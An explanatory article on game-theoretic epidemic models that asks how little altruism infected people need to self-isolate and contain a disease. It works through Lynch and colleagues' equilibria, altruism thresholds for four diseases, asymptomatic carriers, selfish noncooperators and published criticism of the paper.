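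The argument doesn't work in reverse, because people with the same goal can still end up in a bad equilibrium. Two friends who want to spend the evening together may both go to the worse of two cafés, and neither gains by moving alone because they would then be apart. Lynch and colleagues found an equilibrium of this kind at χ = 1 in a version of the model where many infected people never notice they are infected. When all infected people know they are infected and the outbreak starts small, the Herd Immunity equilibrium disappears well below χ = 1, and only the better equilibrium remains.

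At R0 = 3, infected people who value a stranger only a ninth as much as themselves would isolate fully, as the planner wants, if all other infected people did too. D is then 6, and the formula gives ki = 0 for any χ of at least 1/9. Lynch and colleagues derive the same limit for small outbreaks.

Other ways of modelling partial altruism lead to different conclusions. Quaas and colleagues mix the selfish choice with the planner's choice. Lynch and colleagues object that this mixture is a Nash equilibrium only when it is entirely one or the other; at any point in between, somebody could do better by their own standards. Carmona and colleagues instead have each player minimise a mixture of individual and social costs, which gives an equilibrium for every mixture. Under their assumptions, that equilibrium is unique and changes gradually as the social share grows. But no disease passes between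 the players in their model. In the epidemic game, a small fall in altruism can move the population from containing the disease to mass infection.

### Which equilibrium a population would reach

When both equilibria exist, the model does not determine which one a population will reach. Lynch and colleagues call Indefinite Suppression clearly preferable over most of the range, and it is for the population as a whole, but that does not ensure that people will reach it. An infected person has to decide whether to isolate before knowing whether others will, and in the Herd Immunity equilibrium they are right to expect that others won't.

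In the example with χ = 0.01, suppose an infected person can either live normally or cut their activity to 0.29, and is unsure which of the two cities they live in. They lose 0.5 by isolating and avoid harm that they count as 1.0 in the contained city and as almost nothing in the other. They should isolate if they think there is at least about an even chance that other infected people are doing so. Two populations with the same disease and the same altruism can therefore behave differently because their members expect different behavior from each other.

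Lynch and colleagues suggest that governments could use taxes or incentives to keep people in the better equilibrium, but do not calculate how large these would have to be. Carmona and colleagues show more generally that suitable changes to players' costs can make selfish players behave exactly as a planner would choose. In an epidemic, this could mean paying infected people to stay at home. The payments would have to continue for as long as the disease remained a threat, because selfish people would go out again when the money stopped. A temporary payment might be enough for partly altruistic people, because once they expect others to isolate, their altruism gives them a reason to keep isolating.

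Information could have a similar effect. Lynch and colleagues recommend telling the public about an outbreak early and accurately, since Indefinite Suppression requires less altruism when few people are infected. They also hope that showing people that isolation is rational will encourage it. In the model, however, people already know everything about the epidemic and Herd Immunity is still a possible outcome, so facts about the disease alone would not guarantee Indefinite Suppression. People also need a reason to believe that others will act on those facts, and a widely known rule about staying at home when ill might provide one.

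The paper's publicity gives less attention to this condition. In the University of Warwick press release *You don't need to be a saint to self-isolate*, Matthew Turner, the paper's senior author, says that for anyone with even a little altruism, self-isolation is a Nash equilibrium, "meaning you can't do better (even by cheating)". This is true when other infected people isolate and the altruism weight is above the critical value. But if the population is in the Herd Immunity equilibrium, a slightly altruistic person does no better by isolating. In the same press release, Simon Schnyder concludes that people should isolate "even if you don't like granny very much". The model supports that advice if the population is containing the disease or has good reason to expect that it will.

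### Sun's criticism and the reply

T. A. Sun criticised the paper in a 2026 letter, *Technical sophistication is not evidence*. The criticism is known through the reply that Schnyder and colleagues published in July 2026, and they may not have put Sun's case as strongly as Sun would.

Sun points out that people can reduce transmission without avoiding contacts, for example by wearing masks. Schnyder and colleagues agree, but reply that any burdensome behaviour that reduces transmission enters the analysis in much the same way, which they say Sun acknowledges. The reply is fair for the equations, but the numerical results could still change, because wearing a mask is much less of a burden than a week at home and may also reduce transmission less. If masks halved transmission from infected people and R0 were 3, each case would still infect 1.5 others, so people would also have to reduce their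 contacts somewhat to contain the disease.

Sun also questions the assumption that the cost of distancing rises with the square of the contacts given up. Schnyder and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a linear cost would make going from normal life to half one's contacts exactly as hard as going from half to none, which seems unrealistic. They believe that Indefinite Suppression would still occur with a linear cost, though people would then switch between extremes, a pattern called bang–bang. In *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization*, for example, the cost of vaccination is linear, and people seek vaccination at the highest possible rate until a certain moment and then stop completely. In Olson and Reluga's game, healthy people likewise switch from normal life to complete isolation.

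The reply offers no calculation for a linear cost. Suppose full isolation still costs 1, with an altruism weight of χ = 0.01, α = 5 and R0 = 3. If all other infected people isolate completely, someone who goes out infects three people at a harm of 6 each, which they count as 0.18. Isolating would cost them 1, so they go out. Complete isolation by every infected person is therefore not an equilibrium at this altruism weight. The disease could still be contained if roughly 70% of infected people isolated and the rest went out, since an infected person would then be indifferent between isolating and going out. This supports the belief that suppression is still possible with a linear cost, but people would no longer all follow the same simple rule.

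A more basic objection is that different patterns of behaviour need not lead to different epidemics. Schnyder and colleagues reply that they aimed to study well-informed, rational people. Had they assumed instead that distancing is costly but useless, or that people don't know the true costs, the population might have chosen not to change its behaviour. They also deny assuming that more altruism leads to "improved infectious dynamics". The critical altruism emerges at the point where the population can contain the outbreak by itself, and is not part of the objective function.

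Schnyder and colleagues are right about the critical altruism, and the example with χ = 0.01 shows that altruists may do almost nothing if others don't isolate. But their claim that this holds even at high altruism is too strong. In Lynch and colleagues' calculations for α = 5 and R0 = 3, it holds only up to a χ of about 0.07, except in some outbreaks that are already very large when people become aware of them. Above that value, a population of altruists that starts out living normally would not keep doing so.

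The model assumes that fewer contacts mean fewer infections, since it makes transmission proportional to ks · ki. The theory can't establish whether isolation at home lowers transmission that much for a real disease. That would take data, and Lynch and colleagues state that no data underlie their paper. The title of Sun's letter is correct to that extent, but it describes a limit of all purely theoretical work, not an error in this model.

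Finally, Sun describes the work as a study of a few "highly complex models". Schnyder and colleagues reply that theirs is the simplest model for sensibly studying how altruism affects behaviour in an epidemic. It adds one number, χ, to a standard epidemic game, although solving it takes considerable mathematics. Sun proposes a different definition of altruism, based on balancing a person's chance of remaining susceptible against other people's risk of infection. Schnyder and colleagues consider this definition too imprecise to analyse.

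They also report that Indefinite Suppression survives large changes in the cost of infection, R0 and the length of the epidemic, as well as a moderate share of infections without symptoms. They believe the main requirement is that infected people can reduce their contacts to about 1/R0 of normal. These checks vary the model's parameters but still assume random mixing and perfect foresight. Random mixing matters a good deal for an altruist's decision because it makes every stranger in the city equally likely to be the next person infected, whereas real infections pass mostly between people who live, work or study together.

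## Theory: how little altruism is enough, and why

The Indefinite Suppression equilibrium can exist only if infected people cut their contacts to about 1/R0 of normal, so that each case infects no more than one other person. The critical altruism, χc, is therefore close to the weight at which an infected person is only just willing to cut back that far. Lynch and colleagues found a value of 0.00001. χc can be this low because an altruist counts every later infection in the chain they might start, and that chain is very long near the point of containment.

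### The weight needed for full isolation

An infected person's best choice of activity, as before, is:

ki = 1 − (R0 · ks · s / 2) · χ · D

Here D is again the total harm from one more infection, which is α + 1 if all other infected people isolate completely. In that case healthy people live normally, so ks is 1, and at the start s is 1 − i0. Setting ki to zero then gives a general formula for the smallest weight at which infected people isolate completely:

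χ0 = 2 / [(1 − i0) · R0 · (α + 1)]

For R0 = 3, α = 5 and a small outbreak, χ0 is about 0.11 (the one ninth mentioned earlier), which is about 11,000 times the lowest value of χc. Most of this difference comes from D. A small part comes from the fact that someone who only has to help contain the disease can keep a third of their contacts.

### How long the chain becomes

The earlier formula for the length of a chain, 1/(1 − R0 · ki), has no finite value when ki equals 1/R0. Then only immunity limits the chain, and immunity builds up slowly as people recover.

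With ki = 1/R0 and healthy people living normally, the epidemic equations become:

ds/dt = −s · i

di/dt = −(1 − s) · i

Let u = 1 − s be the share of people who have caught the disease so far. While u is small, it grows at the rate i, and i shrinks at the rate u · i, so i + u²/2 stays constant. This sum starts at about i0, and i is zero when the outbreak ends, so u ends at √(2 · i0).

In a city of ten million with 100 infected people, i0 is 0.00001. About 0.45% of residents, or 45,000 people, eventually catch the disease, which is 447 for each initial case. One extra case at the start adds only half that number, because some people in its chain would have caught the disease from someone else. The number it adds is the slope of √(2 · i0):

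1 / √(2 · i0)

For i0 = 0.00001 this is 224 infections.

An extra case later in the outbreak also adds about 224 cases, because i + u²/2 has not changed. Fewer people are infected by then, which lengthens the chain of infections, but more are immune, which shortens it by the same amount. Infected people therefore have the same reason to isolate late as at the start, which fits the almost constant activity that Lynch and colleagues found.

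The chain of infections is longest exactly at the point of containment. If people's altruism is too weak to justify cutting contacts to 1/R0 of their normal level even then, voluntary isolation cannot contain the disease indefinitely.

### The threshold without a vaccine

Each person in the chain bears an illness and the cost of cutting their own contacts to 1/R0. The total harm from one extra case is therefore:

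D = [α + (1 − 1/R0)²] / √(2 · i0)

Putting this into the rule for ki, with ki = 1/R0, and solving for χ gives:

χ∞ ≈ 2(R0 − 1) · √(2 · i0) / [R0² · α + (R0 − 1)²]

The ∞ means nobody expects a vaccine. The argument is heuristic and differs from the paper's derivation, but it leads to the same formula for small outbreaks.

With R0 = 3, α = 4 and i0 = 0.00001, D is about 1,000 and χ∞ is about 0.0004. A person with this weight cares as much about 2,200 strangers together as about themselves. Lynch and colleagues checked their formula against full numerical solutions in which a vaccine arrived after 100 infectious periods, and it matched well when 0.1% to 10% of the population was infected at the start. With fewer people infected at the start, the true threshold was even lower because the vaccine date began to matter.

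### Where "100,000 others" comes from

The paper's abstract and the University of Warwick press release describe a person who values their own life as much as the lives of 100,000 others. That number is the inverse of χc = 0.00001, which comes from the numerical solution for R0 = 3 and α = 5. The solution assumes that a vaccine is due after 100 infectious periods and that people notice the outbreak when one person in 100,000 is infected, which means a few hundred cases in a medium-sized country. For the same disease without a vaccine, the formula for χ∞ gives about 2,700 others instead of 100,000.

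A vaccine can strengthen the motive to isolate even though it cuts every chain of infection short. At one new infection per infectious period, a chain reaches only about 100 infections before the vaccine arrives, compared with 224 without one. Lynch and colleagues say that people have more incentive to distance when the end of the epidemic is in sight, and the rule for ki may explain why.

When infected people return to normal contacts shortly before the vaccine, each case infects more than one other person, so any surviving chain of infection grows. Someone infected a year earlier has to count this late surge as part of the harm from going out. At χ = 0.0001, infected people will hold their activity near one third only if one extra case leads to roughly 800 infections, and they start to relax at the time that makes this true. Most of these infections happen in the surge, and isolating early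 prevents them permanently because the vaccine soon protects the people who would have been infected.

At χ = 0.00001, the same calculation requires chains of about 8,000 infections. If one person in 100,000 is infected at the start, chains of that length would together reach 8% of the population. They would then overlap substantially, and healthy people would begin to protect themselves. The motive to isolate should therefore disappear near this weight, in line with the numerical threshold. Lynch and colleagues also find that healthy people distance mildly near the end when altruism is this low, which fits a late rise in infections.

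They also estimate the threshold for a known vaccine date, though they describe part of the derivation as "a fairly unprincipled approximation". The estimate is only an upper bound on χc, because small departures from constant behaviour let the equilibrium persist at lower weights.

The size of the outbreak matters more when a vaccine is coming. In that case, χc is roughly proportional to i0 in small outbreaks, so people who notice an outbreak when it is a hundred times larger need about a hundred times the altruism. Without a vaccine, χc grows with the square root of i0, so they need ten times as much. Co-author Ryoichi Yamamoto warns in the press release that the altruism required "greatly increases with the size of the outbreak", which is why the paper advises informing the public early.

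The paper also recommends making vaccines available as soon as possible. It estimates that a vaccine within about a year would reduce χc to about a tenth of its value without one. A longer wait gives immunity more time to build up, so chains of infection overlap more and each isolating person prevents fewer infections.

### Estimates for four diseases

Lynch and colleagues applied the no-vaccine formula to four diseases, assuming i0 = 0.00001 for each. They calculated the cost of an infection by multiplying the share of cases that are fatal by the value of the years of life lost, assuming 5 years lost per death for COVID-19 and influenza and 50 for chickenpox and measles. They set the cost of isolating at a week's median income in the United Kingdom. The ratio of these two costs is α.

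| Disease modelled | R0 | Fatal cases | α | Contacts an infected person can keep (1/R0) | χ∞ as published | χ∞ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19-like | 3 | 1% | 4 | 33% | 0.0004 | 0.00045 |
| Influenza-like | 1.7 | 0.1% | 0.4 | 59% | 0.004 | 0.0038 |
| Chickenpox-like | 10 | 0.01% | 0.4 | 10% | 0.00002 | 0.00067 |
| Measles-like | 15 | 1% | 40 | 7% | 0.00001 | 0.000014 |

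The published altruism threshold for chickenpox appears to be a mistake. It matches an α of 40, but the stated costs give 0.4, which makes the threshold more than thirty times higher. The corrected threshold is still low, requiring people to value a stranger's welfare only about 1/1,500 as much as their own. Influenza requires the most altruism of the four diseases, at about 1/260, because each infection does little harm and the disease spreads less easily.

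Counting only deaths leaves out the suffering of illness and any lasting damage, so α is probably too low and the thresholds too high. But a week's income is a poor measure of what somebody who might lose their job stands to lose by isolating. If one person loses ten times as much by isolating as everyone else does, that person needs ten times the altruism, even when all the others isolate.

The threshold χc falls as R0 rises, as Lynch and colleagues write, but according to their formula this holds only when R0 is above about 2. With α = 4, the threshold rises until R0 is about 1.9 and then falls. When a disease barely spreads, a slight reduction in contacts contains it, which takes little altruism. Little is also needed when a disease spreads very easily, because each contact does so much harm that even weak altruism justifies avoiding that contact.

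The low figure for measles also assumes that infected people can give up 93% of their contacts, which would be hard for a patient who lives with a family. In addition, the estimates assume that nobody is immune at the start, which is far from true of measles where most children are vaccinated. Lynch and colleagues call the estimates crude for this and other reasons, but say it is hard to see how different disease parameters could change the general conclusion.

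### What one person's isolation prevents

To support the idea that one infected person may be responsible for many infections, Lynch and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, by Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023). Roberts and colleagues calculated how many infections one person prevents by isolating immediately after catching a disease. They took everyone else's behaviour as given and did not ask why anyone would isolate.

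They count only infections that would not have happened by another route. They call an infection overdetermined if the person would have caught the disease from somebody else anyway. In one of their simulated outbreaks, among 50 people, isolating one patient would have protected four others. Isolating another would have protected only one, because everyone else further down that patient's chain of transmission had a second source of infection.

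Let Rc be the average number of people each case would infect under the current precautions if everyone were susceptible. When Rc is below 1, one person who isolates prevents Rc/(1 − Rc) infections on average. When Rc is above 1, the disease eventually infects a share A of the population, and the number becomes:

R∞ / (1 − R∞), where R∞ = (1 − A) · Rc

R∞ is the number of people each case infects at the end of the epidemic, when many are immune. At Rc = 1.01, one person's isolation prevents about 100 infections. At Rc = 3, it prevents about 0.2, so about five people have to isolate to prevent one infection.

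For a disease with R0 = 3, these formulas show how the benefit depends on the share of other infected people who isolate completely. The last column applies the earlier one-step rule, with the burden of isolating set at 1 and the harm of each infection at 5.

| Other infected people who isolate | Infections that one more person prevents by isolating | Altruism weight at which isolating is worthwhile |
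|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 25% | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 12 | 0.017 |
| 70% | 30 | 0.007 |
| 80% | 7.5 | 0.027 |
| All | 3 | 0.067 |

The weight needed falls more than a hundredfold between the first row and the row for 70%, then rises again because chains of infection die out on their own when most people isolate. These weights apply to a choice between full isolation and normal life. In the model of Lynch and colleagues, people can also reduce their contacts partially, so the thresholds differ, but they depend on other people's behaviour in the same way.

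Where a disease is highly infectious and few people comply, Roberts and colleagues see little ethical reason to punish someone for not isolating, since that person's choice makes little difference to the total. They conclude that paid sick leave and rapid tests do the most good when Rc is near 1. This is also when a person may reasonably think that their own risk is negligible and that precautions no longer matter.

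### What the small weight means

"Valuing one's own life as equivalent to 100,000 others" would be near-total indifference in most situations. Someone with χ = 0.00001 would spend a week alone to spare strangers an illness five times as bad as that week only if it prevented at least 20,000 such illnesses. In the equilibrium they give up about two thirds of their contacts, which is less of a burden than a week alone, but they must still believe that doing so prevents many thousands of infections.

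The numbers behind the threshold are less extreme without a vaccine. An infected person who reduces their activity from 1 to one third infects two fewer people, each of whom would have started a chain of 224 infections, so isolating prevents about 450 infections. With a fatality rate of 1%, that prevents four or five deaths, at a cost to the person of less than half a week's income. The theory shows that a modest sacrifice has a very large expected benefit under these conditions, not that people will make large sacrifices for small benefits to others.

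These benefits cannot be added up across people, because the same later infection would count once for every person earlier in the chain who could have stopped it. In the city of ten million, about 45,000 people catch the disease and each prevents about 450 infections by isolating, which would add up to about 20 million infections, twice the number of residents. Crediting each person with the full 450 is still correct for their own decision, because they are asking what would change if they alone went out. But the 450 does not measure how much blame someone deserves for going out, or how many infections a campaign would prevent by persuading many people to isolate.

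The chain also takes a long time. Each case infects about one other person per infectious period, so with a period of one week the first hundred infections take about two years. Lynch and colleagues do not discount future infections, so one that is two years away counts as much as one next week. Someone who considered only the next three months would count about 14 infections in the chain instead of 224, and would need 16 times as much altruism. Roberts and colleagues warn that results near Rc = 1 are sensitive to seasons and changes in policy, because the chains last so long.

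For diseases such as COVID-19, a few infected people cause most infections and most cause none. Under the distribution that Roberts and colleagues use to represent this, about 62% of infected people would infect nobody even with an Rc of 3. Isolating prevents the same number of infections on average as it would without superspreading, but that average comes from rare, very large chains. A rational altruist responds to the average, whereas somebody who judges by experience will probably find that going out while ill did no visible harm.

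### Knowing the outbreak and relying on others

At the threshold itself, the equilibrium fails if infected people expect others to be even slightly more active than containment allows. With i0 = 0.00001 and no vaccine, if an infected person expects 1% more activity, the chain of infections they count shrinks from 224 to about 90, and isolating is no longer worth it to them. If they expect 10% more, the chain shrinks to about nine.

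A population with more altruism can recover from larger lapses in isolation. In the earlier example with χ = 0.01, infected people settle at an activity of 0.29. If they all became somewhat more active, chains of infection would lengthen and each person would have a stronger reason to cut back. By the formulas above, this correction works until average activity reaches about 0.37. Beyond that, so many people would be infected by someone else anyway that the reason to isolate weakens and people return to normal life. Suppression therefore becomes possible at χc, but a real population would need a weight well above χc to withstand ordinary lapses and mistaken expectations.

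Infected people must also recognise the danger while the outbreak is small, which is when isolation requires the least altruism in the theory. *To isolate or not to isolate* (2022) models altruism differently and reaches the opposite result. In its model, infected people weigh the inconvenience of isolating against the perceived burden on others, which grows with cases and deaths. They mostly go out early on, when little harm is visible, and become more willing to isolate as deaths increase.

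Altruists in one of the two models foresee the infections they could still prevent, while those in the other respond to how bad the epidemic has already become. *Modelling pandemic behaviour using an economic multiplayer game* (2022) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, so they may be unwilling to make sacrifices while case numbers are low. If this conjecture is right, people will care least about isolating when, according to the theory, it would do the most good.

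### Who meets whom

All these chain lengths assume random mixing, in which each new case can infect almost anyone in the population, so a chain can reach 224 people or more before immunity limits it. Relatives and colleagues also meet each other, so several may catch the disease from the same source, and isolating one may prevent fewer infections than the formula suggests. But most people care more about relatives and colleagues than about strangers, so they may be more willing to isolate to protect them.

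Roberts and colleagues make the same assumption about mixing and leave populations with distinct groups to future work. Even the direction of the effect of dropping this assumption is hard to predict. *Quarantine Games on Networks* (Amaral, 2026) compares simulations of voluntary quarantine in which people meet only their neighbours on a grid with simulations in which the same number of contacts are assigned at random. On average, outbreaks were larger on the grid at intermediate transmission but smaller at higher transmission.

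## Theory: infections without symptoms, and people who are fully selfish

The altruism thresholds calculated so far assume that infected people know they are infected. Someone infected without symptoms has no reason to isolate, however much they care about strangers. Lynch and colleagues therefore solved a version of their game in which some infected people never find out. In this version, a very small altruism weight can still contain the disease, but only if enough infected people learn of their infection. At R0 = 3, two thirds of them need to find out.

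### Adding carriers who don't know

This version uses an SAIR model, which adds a group a, for asymptomatic, to the usual three. Everyone who catches the disease enters this group first. They can infect others but feel nothing, so they behave like healthy people and choose the activity ks. A share σ of them later develop symptoms, move to the infected group i and choose the activity ki. The rest recover without ever learning that they had the disease. With both groups equally infectious, the equations are:

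ds/dt = −R0 · ks · s · (ks · a + ki · i)

da/dt = R0 · ks · s · (ks · a + ki · i) − a/(1 − σ)

di/dt = σ · a/(1 − σ) − i

On average, infected people leave the symptom-free group after 1 − σ infectious periods. A share σ of them then spend one more period with symptoms. The average infectious time is therefore (1 − σ) + σ, which is one period, so R0 keeps its usual meaning. Only people with symptoms bear the infection cost α. People who recover without symptoms don't know they are immune, so they go on behaving as if they were at risk.

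The condition for containing the disease follows from counting infections. If healthy people live normally, an average case causes R0 · (1 − σ) infections during the symptom-free stage and R0 · σ · ki afterwards. The total must not exceed one:

R0 · (1 − σ) + R0 · σ · ki ≤ 1

Solving for ki gives the most activity that people with symptoms can allow themselves:

ki ≤ 1 − (R0 − 1)/(R0 · σ)

If everyone develops symptoms, σ is 1 and the limit is 1/R0, as before. With R0 = 3 and σ = 0.8, an average case causes 0.6 infections before anyone could know, so it can cause at most 0.4 afterwards if the total is to stay at or below 1. Without isolation it would cause 2.4 afterwards, so people with symptoms have to cut their activity to 0.4/2.4, or about 0.17 of normal, which is half the limit of 1/3 that applies when every case has symptoms.

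People with symptoms can't do more than isolate completely. Setting ki to zero gives the smallest symptomatic fraction at which their isolation alone is enough:

σ* = 1 − 1/R0

This is also the formula for the herd immunity threshold. Both are the share of potential transmission that has to disappear, through isolation in one case and immunity in the other.

| Disease modelled | R0 | σ* | Activity allowed if σ = 0.95 | Activity allowed if σ = 0.8 |
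|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza-like | 1.7 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| COVID-19-like | 3 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Chickenpox-like | 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Isolation is not enough |
| Measles-like | 15 | 0.93 | 0.02 | Isolation is not enough |

Of the four diseases, the measles-like one needed the least altruism but can allow for the fewest carriers who don't know they are infected. The influenza-like disease needed the most altruism and can allow for the most such carriers.

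Lynch and colleagues checked the formula by computing the critical altruism χc for many combinations of R0 and σ, with α = 5, one person in 100,000 infected at the start and a vaccine after 50 infectious periods. Wherever σ was above σ*, χc stayed very small and the epidemic looked much as it does when every case has symptoms. The earlier rule for an infected person's activity suggests that, at R0 = 3 and without a vaccine, the altruism needed only about doubles as σ falls from 1 to 0.67. At σ = 0.67, people with symptoms have to give up all their contacts instead of two thirds of them, and each infection they prevent would have done somewhat less harm on average, because a third of infected people don't suffer.

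### What σ measures, and where COVID-19 falls

In this model, σ sets both the share of patients who develop symptoms and the length of the symptom-free stage, so its value can't simply be taken from the share with symptoms in a real disease. At σ = 0.8, the symptom-free stage lasts a fifth of an infectious period on average. People who never develop symptoms are infectious only during this stage, so at R0 = 3 they infect 0.6 others on average, while people who do develop symptoms would infect 3.6 if they lived normally. Real carriers without symptoms may stay infectious for much longer than this stage lasts in the model.

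The share of transmission that would take place after people know they are infected has to exceed σ*. Suppose 80% of infected people develop symptoms, everyone is infectious for the same length of time, and those with symptoms notice them halfway through that time. Then only 40% of transmission happens after people notice symptoms. Even if everyone with symptoms isolated completely as soon as they noticed them, each case at R0 = 3 would still infect 1.8 others.

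Toxvaerd (2022), in *Silent Spreaders*, notes that estimates for COVID-19 vary widely but that most studies suggest as many as half of infected people show no symptoms. That would make σ about 0.5, below the σ* of 0.67 needed for containment at R0 = 3. If silent cases are half of all cases but each is only half as infectious as a case with symptoms, they account for a third of transmission, the most that containment allows. But this still assumes that everyone with symptoms notices them at once and then sees nobody. The threshold of 0.0004 that Lynch and colleagues give for a COVID-19-like disease therefore applies to a disease whose carriers learn they are infected far more reliably than COVID-19 patients could from their symptoms.

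Influenza looks more favourable, since more than half of cases could be silent at R0 = 1.7. However, *Assessing the Role of Voluntary Self-Isolation in the Control of Pandemic Influenza* (2015) notes that clinical evidence on silent influenza is extremely scarce, and that its frequency and infectiousness are hard to establish.

*Behavioral Economics in the Epidemiology of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) points out that silent carriers can spread more disease than people with symptoms because they take fewer precautions. This can happen even when silent carriers are less infectious. If people with symptoms cut their contacts to a third of normal and silent carriers don't cut theirs, a silent carrier spreads more disease if they are more than a third as infectious as someone with symptoms.

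### Below the threshold

When σ is below σ*, carriers who don't know they are infected can keep the epidemic growing by themselves. With R0 = 3 and σ = 0.5, an average case infects 1.5 others before or without learning of the infection. Lynch and colleagues find that suppression is still possible in this example, but it splits into two equilibria.

In the better outcome, part of the population catches the disease first, and people with symptoms can contain it by isolating once enough others are immune. For the numbers above, the susceptible share must fall to two thirds. In the worse outcome, people who believe they are healthy distance a little for as long as the threat lasts. Carriers without symptoms and the healthy people they meet both cut back, so the reduction counts twice. An activity level of about 0.82 is then enough if everyone with symptoms isolates fully.

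If everyone gives up 18% of their contacts for 50 infectious periods, the total burden per person is about 1.7 times that of one period of full isolation. Letting a third of the population catch the disease has a lower burden, averaging 1.0 per person at α = 5, because only half of those infected fall ill and have to isolate. The second figure leaves out the temporary distancing needed to keep infections from overshooting a third, so the real difference is smaller. If the vaccine were due in 20 periods instead of 50, steady distancing would be less of a burden than letting the disease spread.

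The altruism needed is also much larger below σ*, typically by several orders of magnitude. This is probably because people without symptoms also have to give up contacts. If one in 1,000 of them carries the disease, a contact given up by one of them prevents on average only about a thousandth as many infections as one given up by a patient with symptoms, so they must care much more about strangers to be willing to stay at home.

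Both equilibria can exist at χ = 1, so equal concern for others doesn't guarantee the best outcome. When everyone else is keeping the disease down by distancing, hardly anyone is immune, so a single lapse could start a long chain of infections, and each person has good reason to keep distancing.

Lynch and colleagues also let χ exceed 1, so that people value a stranger above themselves, and call such people hyperaltruistic. In their example with χ = 10, the population distances indefinitely and ends up worse off than it could be at χ = 1. This surprised them, but the altruism weight helps explain it. A person with χ = 10 will accept a loss of 1 to spare others a total loss of just over 0.1. When everybody does this for everybody else, each person loses 1 and is spared little more than 0.1.

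### Selfish people as unaware carriers

Someone who knows they are infected but doesn't care about others goes out as usual, so they affect the people they meet in the same way as someone infected without symptoms. Lynch and colleagues use this similarity to extend their result to mixed populations. They suggest reading σ as the share of infected people who know they are infected and are altruistic, and conclude that suppression is still possible with a moderate number of completely selfish people. The 2015 influenza model uses the same simplification, that people with symptoms who refuse to stay at home infect as many others as they would if nobody isolated.

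The two shares multiply, so too few people may isolate even when both shares are high. If 80% of infected people know their status and 80% of those are altruistic, the share that isolates is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, just under the 0.67 needed at R0 = 3. Each case then infects 1.08 others even if all the aware altruists isolate completely. By the final-size equation, about 14% of the population would catch the disease if nobody else reacted, compared with 94% if nobody isolated.

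So narrowly missing σ* need not lead to disaster if the altruists isolate, but they need to be more altruistic to do so. By the method used earlier for different shares of isolating people, one person's isolation in this population prevents about 34 infections, which justifies a full week at home only if their altruism weight is at least about 0.006. That is 600 times the lowest threshold Lynch and colleagues found.

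Even well above σ*, selfish people shift some of the burden onto altruists. Suppose everyone knows when they are infected, R0 is 3 and a fifth of the population is selfish. The altruists then have to cut their activity to 0.17 instead of 0.33. Because the loss grows with the square of the reduction, each altruist who falls ill bears a loss over 50% larger than in a population without selfish people.

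Lynch and colleagues argue for the analogy in their discussion but did not simulate it. It holds best when the disease is rare, because healthy people then live normally and an unaware carrier is as active as a selfish patient. Once healthy people start to distance, unaware carriers do too, but selfish patients do not. In the example with R0 = 3, where half of all infected people isolate fully, healthy people need to give up 18% of their contacts if the other half are unaware and 33% if the other half are selfish. The loss to each healthy person is more than three times as large in the selfish case. Selfish people who are still healthy would not help much either, since they distance only when the disease is common enough to frighten them.

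Selfishness differs from ignorance in two more ways. First, a selfish person who has recovered knows it and can safely return to normal life, while people who recovered without symptoms keep taking precautions they no longer need. Second, selfish people respond to money and penalties. Sick pay can persuade someone who knows they are ill to stay at home, but it has no such effect on someone who hasn't noticed their infection.

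### What a few noncooperators do to everyone else

In Lynch and colleagues' game, altruists can make up for selfish people by isolating more strictly. Other people's recklessness can also discourage caution. Enright and Kao (2015), in *A Few Bad Apples*, simulated 1,024 farms on a grid, where neighbouring farms can infect each other. Each turn, every farmer chooses between a safe action, such as buying certified disease-free animals, and a riskier one that pays slightly better as long as nothing goes wrong. Farmers learn from the payoffs they receive. Recovered herds can catch the disease again.

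Enright and Kao then made a few farmers, the noncooperators, choose the risky action every time. When that action carried a 30% chance of bringing in the disease, the share of infected farms rose by about 15 percentage points if 1% of farmers were noncooperators, and by about 23 if 5% were. Noncooperators bring in infections and pass them to their neighbours, whose own caution then no longer keeps their herds healthy. Some of the neighbours give it up, so the risky behaviour spreads along with the disease. When the risky action was less dangerous, a few noncooperators had much less effect, because many ordinary farmers were already choosing it.

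These figures come from simulated farmers who compare their results with a fixed estimate of what each action should yield. Farmers who relied only on their own experience generally did worse. If one of them took the safe action early on and the herd fell ill anyway, that farmer might never try it again.

The contrast with Lynch and colleagues arises because caution protects different people. In this simulation, the safe action lowers a farmer's risk of bringing infection in from outside but not the risk of passing it to a neighbour. That protection is less valuable when the neighbours are infected anyway. An altruistic patient isolates to protect other people, and as long as the disease remains contained, a few noncooperators give the patient more reason to isolate by making each chain of infection longer. The farm results therefore bear more on healthy people's caution than on isolation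 by the sick. They also show that a minority of 1% can matter a great deal when people react to their neighbours' luck instead of calculating the effects of their own choices.

When Enright and Kao also placed the noncooperators next to one another, fewer farms became infected, because a noncooperator surrounded by other noncooperators has no cautious neighbors to infect or discourage.

### People who wonder whether they have had it

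Lynch and colleagues assume that people who have never had symptoms always act as if they might still be at risk. This is hard to believe in a long epidemic, because someone who has spent a year among infected people without developing symptoms might well conclude that they have already had the disease.

Toxvaerd models this inference for self-interested people. If s is the susceptible share of the population, a person who has never had symptoms is still susceptible with probability:

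s / [s + (1 − σ) · (1 − s)]

If a third of infections are silent, the probability that someone without symptoms so far has never caught the disease falls to 75% by the time half the population has caught it, and to 43% when 80% have. Toxvaerd calls the result a fatalism effect, since people take fewer precautions as they become surer that they have already been infected. They also fear the disease less from the beginning, because they might not notice it if they caught it. But silent carriers who still believe they are at risk keep some distance from other people, which counteracts these effects by making going out safer for everybody. Healthy people then have less reason to be careful.

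In Toxvaerd's simulation, where R0 is 3.75, more people catch the disease than would if everyone knew their status, but fewer fall ill and total welfare is higher. The welfare result depends on silent infections doing no harm, as Toxvaerd acknowledges in a note about long-term consequences.

The less likely someone is to be still susceptible, the more likely they are to have the disease now or to have had it. An altruist would want to know which, but the people in Toxvaerd's model have no such concern. *Asymptomatic individuals can increase the final epidemic size under adaptive human behavior* (2021) adds that other people judge by symptoms too, which Lynch and colleagues also leave out. People keep away from someone who coughs and relax around a carrier without symptoms, so the carrier does more harm than a model in which people are equally cautious around everyone would predict.

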